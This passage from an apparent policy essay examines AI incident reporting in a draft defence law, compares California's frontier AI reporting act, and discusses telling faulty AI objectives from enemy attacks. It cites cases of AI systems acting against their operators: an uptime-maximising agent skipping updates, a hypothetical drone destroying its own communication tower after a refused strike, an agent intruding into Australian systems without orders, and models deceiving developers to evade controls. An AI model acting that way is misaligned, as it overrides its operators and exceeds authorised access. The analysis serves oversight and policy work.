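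The end of the definition supports the broader reading, since unintended behaviour can occur without anyone exploiting anything. The drafters could remove the doubt by putting "systemic issue" first in the list.

An official would then sort each report by whether it needs a response across the department, within one programme or locally. This helps with faulty objectives because the level of response partly reflects how many offices a fault could affect. A bad instruction in one office is a local problem, but a bad reward in a model that many offices share could make every copy fail together.

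Sorting incidents by severity helps less with the repair. For the most serious category, the department would need a corrective action plan and proof that someone had implemented its measures before the system returned to use. An office could respond to the uptime failure by adding a filter for tickets, prove that the filter was running, and start using the agent again. A good official would probably object, because the official in charge also has to identify recurring failure modes, but the text doesn't require proof that the measures address the cause.

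Congress would get an annual report from 2027 to 2031 with the number of reports in each category. Fifty attacks could produce the same figures as fifty faulty objectives. Summaries of trends might reveal the difference, if the official looked for it. Two extra fields would fix this. One would record whether an adversary was involved (yes, no or unknown), and the other would record what the repair changed. The first field must allow "unknown", and officials should be able to revise that answer later, as Anthropic did.

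The section's protection for people who report in good faith is especially useful when they report faulty objectives. The victim of an attack can blame the attacker, but an operator who reports a bad objective may be reporting his own mistake. Under the draft, the department could not punish him for the report alone.

### What a report has to contain

*When it comes to AI incidents*, the guest post on the OECD's site that compared accidents with attacks, offers a strong argument for recording the cause early. The OECD's framework for reporting AI incidents collects information that is useful for all of them. To decide when to publish a warning, security teams also need to know how widely an exploit is known, how common the affected component is, and whether other products share it. If attackers already know about a weakness, a public warning does little harm, but if few people know, it may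 be better to wait until users can install a fix.

A company can usually disclose a faulty objective as soon as it finds one. A warning that the objective "maximise uptime" leads agents to skip updates would help other companies, though an intruder might also use it to look for unpatched servers. Treating every AI incident as a vulnerability to be kept secret would delay such warnings.

The post also describes the opposite mistake, in which security professionals demand detailed documentation of an attack for every incident. This can obscure what matters in cases involving human rights or robots, where there may have been no attack. The post suggests either leaving security incidents out of the common framework or adding extra fields that apply only to them. It also recommends a clear route from one kind of report to the other, because people often can't tell at first whether an incident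 reveals a weakness.

California has already enacted a reporting law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. Its definition of these incidents separates causes better than Section 1501 does. One kind is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury. Another is loss of control over a model with the same result. A third is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

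But the thresholds are high. Nobody died or was injured in the Medicare breach or in Anthropic's four cases, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything, so probably none of the five would have required a report under this definition. Section 1501 would cover similar events inside the defence department, but it would not record their cause. A better law would combine Section 1501's wide definition with the Californian law's separate categories of cause.

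### Malfunction or enemy action?

In a military setting, mislabeling an incident could do more harm than reporting it late. There seems to be no public case of armed forces mistaking a faulty AI objective for an enemy attack, so this danger is speculative, but older technology has produced similar errors. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The Stuxnet worm caused the opposite mistake by damaging Iranian centrifuges while showing operators normal readings, which made sabotage look like mechanical trouble.

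Hoffman and Kim (2023), in *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, argue that technical failures of AI add a new source of uncertainty to a crisis and could combine with human and strategic pressures to cause miscalculation. Their argument covers AI failures in general, but it applies well to faulty objectives because a system that competently pursues a bad objective doesn't look broken.

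Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone is a good example. After it destroys the communication tower, its commander knows that a tower is gone and a link is dead. An enemy strike would leave the same evidence. By Bayes' rule, the commander's odds should change as follows:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if attack) / P(evidence if faulty objective)

If the tower was equally likely to be ruined whether or not there was an attack, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the ruins don't change the odds of an attack. A commander who thought an attack 5% likely in peacetime still thinks so. One who thought it 60% likely in a crisis also keeps that estimate, and may prepare to retaliate.

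A record of the drone's target selection could change that. Suppose it shows that the drone chose the tower just after the operator refused a strike. If such a record would appear in 90% of faulty-objective cases but 10% of attacks, the second commander's estimate that this was an attack would fall from 60% to about 14%. These figures are invented, but they show why the Senate's proposal to keep such records could matter during a crisis as well as in a later inquiry.

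The opposite error would also do harm. If an enemy spoofs the drone's sensors and engineers conclude that the scoring rule is at fault, they may work on a new rule for weeks while the spoofing continues. The commander might leave the drone's data links open all that time.

Asking a language model about the cause would not necessarily help. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models act as the leaders of simulated nations, and all five showed some tendency to escalate. The study did not test whether models can tell accidents from attacks, and the models it used are now old. A direct test would describe the same damage to current models, vary the cause, and measure how often they recommend retaliation.

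One country's AI agent could also break into another country's systems without orders, as OpenAI's did in Australia. Australia and the United States are allies, and the company eventually explained what had happened. A rival might reasonably assume that the intrusion was deliberate and dismiss the explanation as an excuse. States could agree in advance how to notify each other of such intrusions and what records to share. The records would have to be hard to forge, because a government that had ordered an intrusion could also blame a faulty objective.
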